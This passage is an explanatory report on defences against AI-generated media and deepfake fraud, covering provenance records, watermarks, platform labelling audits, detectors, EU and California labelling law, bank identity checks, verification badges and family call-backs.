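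| 99% | 92% |

In June 2025, PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reported that practically no photos online carried a provenance record, and criticized the industry for putting its effort into marking AI images instead. New laws may widen this imbalance. Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency* cites new regulations as the reason the company began automatically attaching records to AI-generated and AI-edited content in August 2026.

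C2PA advises people to be cautious about files with missing records. This will be good advice once nearly all genuine photos have records, but until then it casts doubt on far more genuine photos than fake ones.

### Watermarks from the generator

A generator adds a watermark by making tiny changes to the pixels or sound that people do not notice, and a matching detector looks for the pattern these changes form. The pattern is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot that would remove a signed record. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes how the company added SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, to its images in May and its audio in July, alongside signed records.

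OpenAI also opened a public checker. If it finds no mark, the result is inconclusive, because somebody may have removed one. At launch it recognised only OpenAI's own content, so a person with a suspicious image might have to try several companies' tools. A criminal can also choose a generator that adds no watermark, and a parent trying to judge whether a voice on a live call is real has no file to upload.

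Even a clear watermark does not show that anyone is lying. Farid (2024), in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*, mentions the US congresswoman Jennifer Wexton, who used an AI-generated version of her voice to address the House of Representatives after an illness weakened her real one.

Watermarks and signed records can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that a file can carry a valid signed record of human authorship while its pixels contain an AI generator's watermark. A checker that reads only the record would miss the contradiction.

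### What platforms keep and show

In October 2025, The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) tested how eight social platforms handled a clip from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. All eight removed the clip's signed record. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was altered or synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see this.

Indicator ran a larger test in the same month and repeated it in March 2026. In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and posted them on four platforms (*Drowning in AI Slop*).

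| Test | Platforms | AI content that platforms labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok, YouTube | 169 of 516 posts (33%) |
| Indicator, March 2026 | The same five | From 15 of 105 images on Instagram (14%) to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube | 36 of 59 uploads (61%), from 41% on X to 82% on Instagram |

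Labelling seems to be improving, although the tests used different tools and the last one was small. Platforms still miss some marks. In the September test, 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable signals, yet TikTok labelled neither of the two from OpenAI. This is partly because companies put their marks in different places. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognise some of Meta's AI images in March because they did not read the metadata field that Meta used.

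In September, platforms also still removed most signals from the files, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own checkers can detect. This suggests that watermarks survive uploads better than signed records do.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 400 real posts found by searching for subjects such as wars, floods and Donald Trump. They judged 43 of these to be deepfakes under the EU's definition, and only 14 of the 43 had a platform's AI label. A missing label was therefore little reassurance, since roughly 8 percent of the unlabelled posts were deepfakes, compared with 11 percent of all 400. The true share of deepfakes was probably higher, because the researchers counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation.

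### Detecting fakes without a mark

When a file has no mark, software can look for traces that generators leave. A detector learns these traces from examples, but a new generator may leave different ones. A detector's high accuracy on the generators it was trained on is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on new ones.

Sun and colleagues report that detection of AI voices lags behind detection of AI images and video. In one study they review, detectors and people tended to fail on the same types of fake, which makes a detector less useful as a second opinion. In another, several detectors wrongly flagged genuine speech more often than people did. In August 2026, Indicator looked for detectors from thirteen companies. It found them for six and fooled all but one.

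YouTube introduced an internal detector in May 2026. In the September test, it labelled a video from the generator Luma that had no machine-readable signal, but missed videos from OpenAI, Grok and Kling. Creators can remove labels that come from this detector, but not those based on more reliable signals. This protects honest creators from false labels, but also lets dishonest creators remove correct ones.

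### Labelling law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act covers both companies that provide AI systems and organisations that use them. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) gives the main duties and dates.

| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Make sure users know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
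| Providers of new generators | Put machine-readable marks in the output | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of generators already on the market by then | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| Organisations that publish AI content | Disclose deepfakes, and AI text on matters of public interest that no person has reviewed | 2 August 2026 |

The four-month delay for older generators ended only this week, so none of the audits could measure its full effect. The EU also postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

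The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and this exemption may cover many of those who post deepfakes. It requires the provider of an AI generator to mark the output, but the mark helps viewers only if the platform keeps it. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels among the measures that very large platforms can take to reduce risks, but does not directly require labels.

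The Washington Post reports that California's governor signed a law in October 2025 requiring large platforms to make information about a file's AI origins "conspicuously available". The requirement, part of AB 853, takes effect in January 2027. According to Indicator, India, South Korea and Vietnam had also approved labelling rules or were about to bring them into force by March 2026.

### Fake faces at the bank

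Labelling rules do little to help a bank decide whether the face on its screen belongs to a real customer, because a criminal has no reason to label a fake face and can use software that adds no marks. Jakimenko (2026), in *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, says the AI Act has a "gaping hole" where identity verification rules should be. Disrupts' *Fintech built its front door around a face* gives her example of a fraudster who used deepfakes to open 46 accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO.

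Jakimenko runs a media forensics company (American Banker, *Julia Jakimenko*), so she would benefit if banks bought more detection software. She is right that marking AI content does not verify a customer, but other EU law covers customer verification. *European Union sets new identity verification standards under AMLR* (Liang, 2026) describes draft standards under the EU's anti-money-laundering regulation. They set common rules for checking documents, official electronic identities and alternative ways of signing up customers online. How much they help will depend on whether the permitted methods can withstand a live deepfake.

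### Who issues the credentials

On social media, a badge beside an account's name can save readers from having to find out who runs it. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon spread widely and US share prices briefly dropped. Just Security's *What Happens When We Get What We Pay for* attributes part of the image's reach to a verified account called "Bloomberg Feed", which had no connection to Bloomberg News. The account's owner had bought the badge from X, which had started selling verification to anyone for a monthly fee and gave paying users' posts more prominence.

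Meta and LinkedIn did check identity. Meta sold badges and gave identical ones to some notable accounts, while LinkedIn could require people to give biometric data to a partner company. The article, by a former human rights lawyer at Twitter, argues that verification is a public good because it mainly helps the people who read an account. An aid organisation might not pay for a badge even if refugees need it to know the account is real, while Taliban officials bought theirs. Free badges for important accounts would help, but the platform would then have to decide which accounts are important.

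A personhood credential would let someone prove to websites that they are a real person without giving a name, after an issuer had checked this once. This could make it harder for one operator to run thousands of fake accounts, but a real person could still lie or rent out the credential. To stop people from getting several credentials, the issuer would need a way to recognise repeat applicants, such as official documents or biometrics. Requiring documents could shut out people who have none, and the issuer would hold data that a government or thief might want.

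C2PA has similar power over media because it decides which signers its checkers call "trusted". By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed its assessment, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. The World Privacy Forum warns that people may trust a file less if it has no record. A witness who films police violence may need to remove the time, place and device from the recording for their own safety, and would then look less credible than someone who could safely use an approved camera and keep those details.

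### What a phone call can do

A call-back needs no new equipment. Farid describes a mother who received a call in early 2023 from what sounded like her kidnapped teenage daughter, with a demand for $50,000. She called her husband and learned that the girl was safe at home. A call-back can therefore work even if the person being impersonated does not answer, as long as somebody else knows where they are.

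A passphrase can help when a call-back reaches nobody. Family members agree on it in person, keep it out of their messages, and ask for it when a call involves danger or money. But a frightened child might forget it, and a criminal who tricks one relative into revealing it can use it on another. It also works only between people who have planned ahead.

In the earlier example, each call-back took $5 worth of the receiver's time. Signed records and watermarks are expensive to introduce, but software can then check each file for very little money, so they suit published media much better than call-backs do. The deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found had a median of 160,000 views. If each view led to a one-minute check, people would spend about 2,700 hours on one such post, while the platform could check it once for everyone.

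For a private request for money, call-backs have the advantage over signed media and watermarks. Signatures and watermarks help only if the criminal uses software that adds them and every company that handles the file preserves them, whereas a call-back depends on the recipient feeling able to make it and on someone answering.

### Genuine speakers and false claims

*Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) notes that signed records do not prove that content is true. The same applies to watermark checks, verified accounts and call-backs. Suppose a minister posts a video in which she says that crime has halved. Even if her camera signed the recording, it has no AI watermark, her account is verified, and her office confirms by phone that she said it, crime may still have risen.

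To check the minister's claim, someone has to find the crime figures, see what they count, and ask whether she chose an unusual year for comparison. Knowing who is speaking lets people consider the speaker's record, but that record is informative only if somebody has checked enough of their earlier claims.
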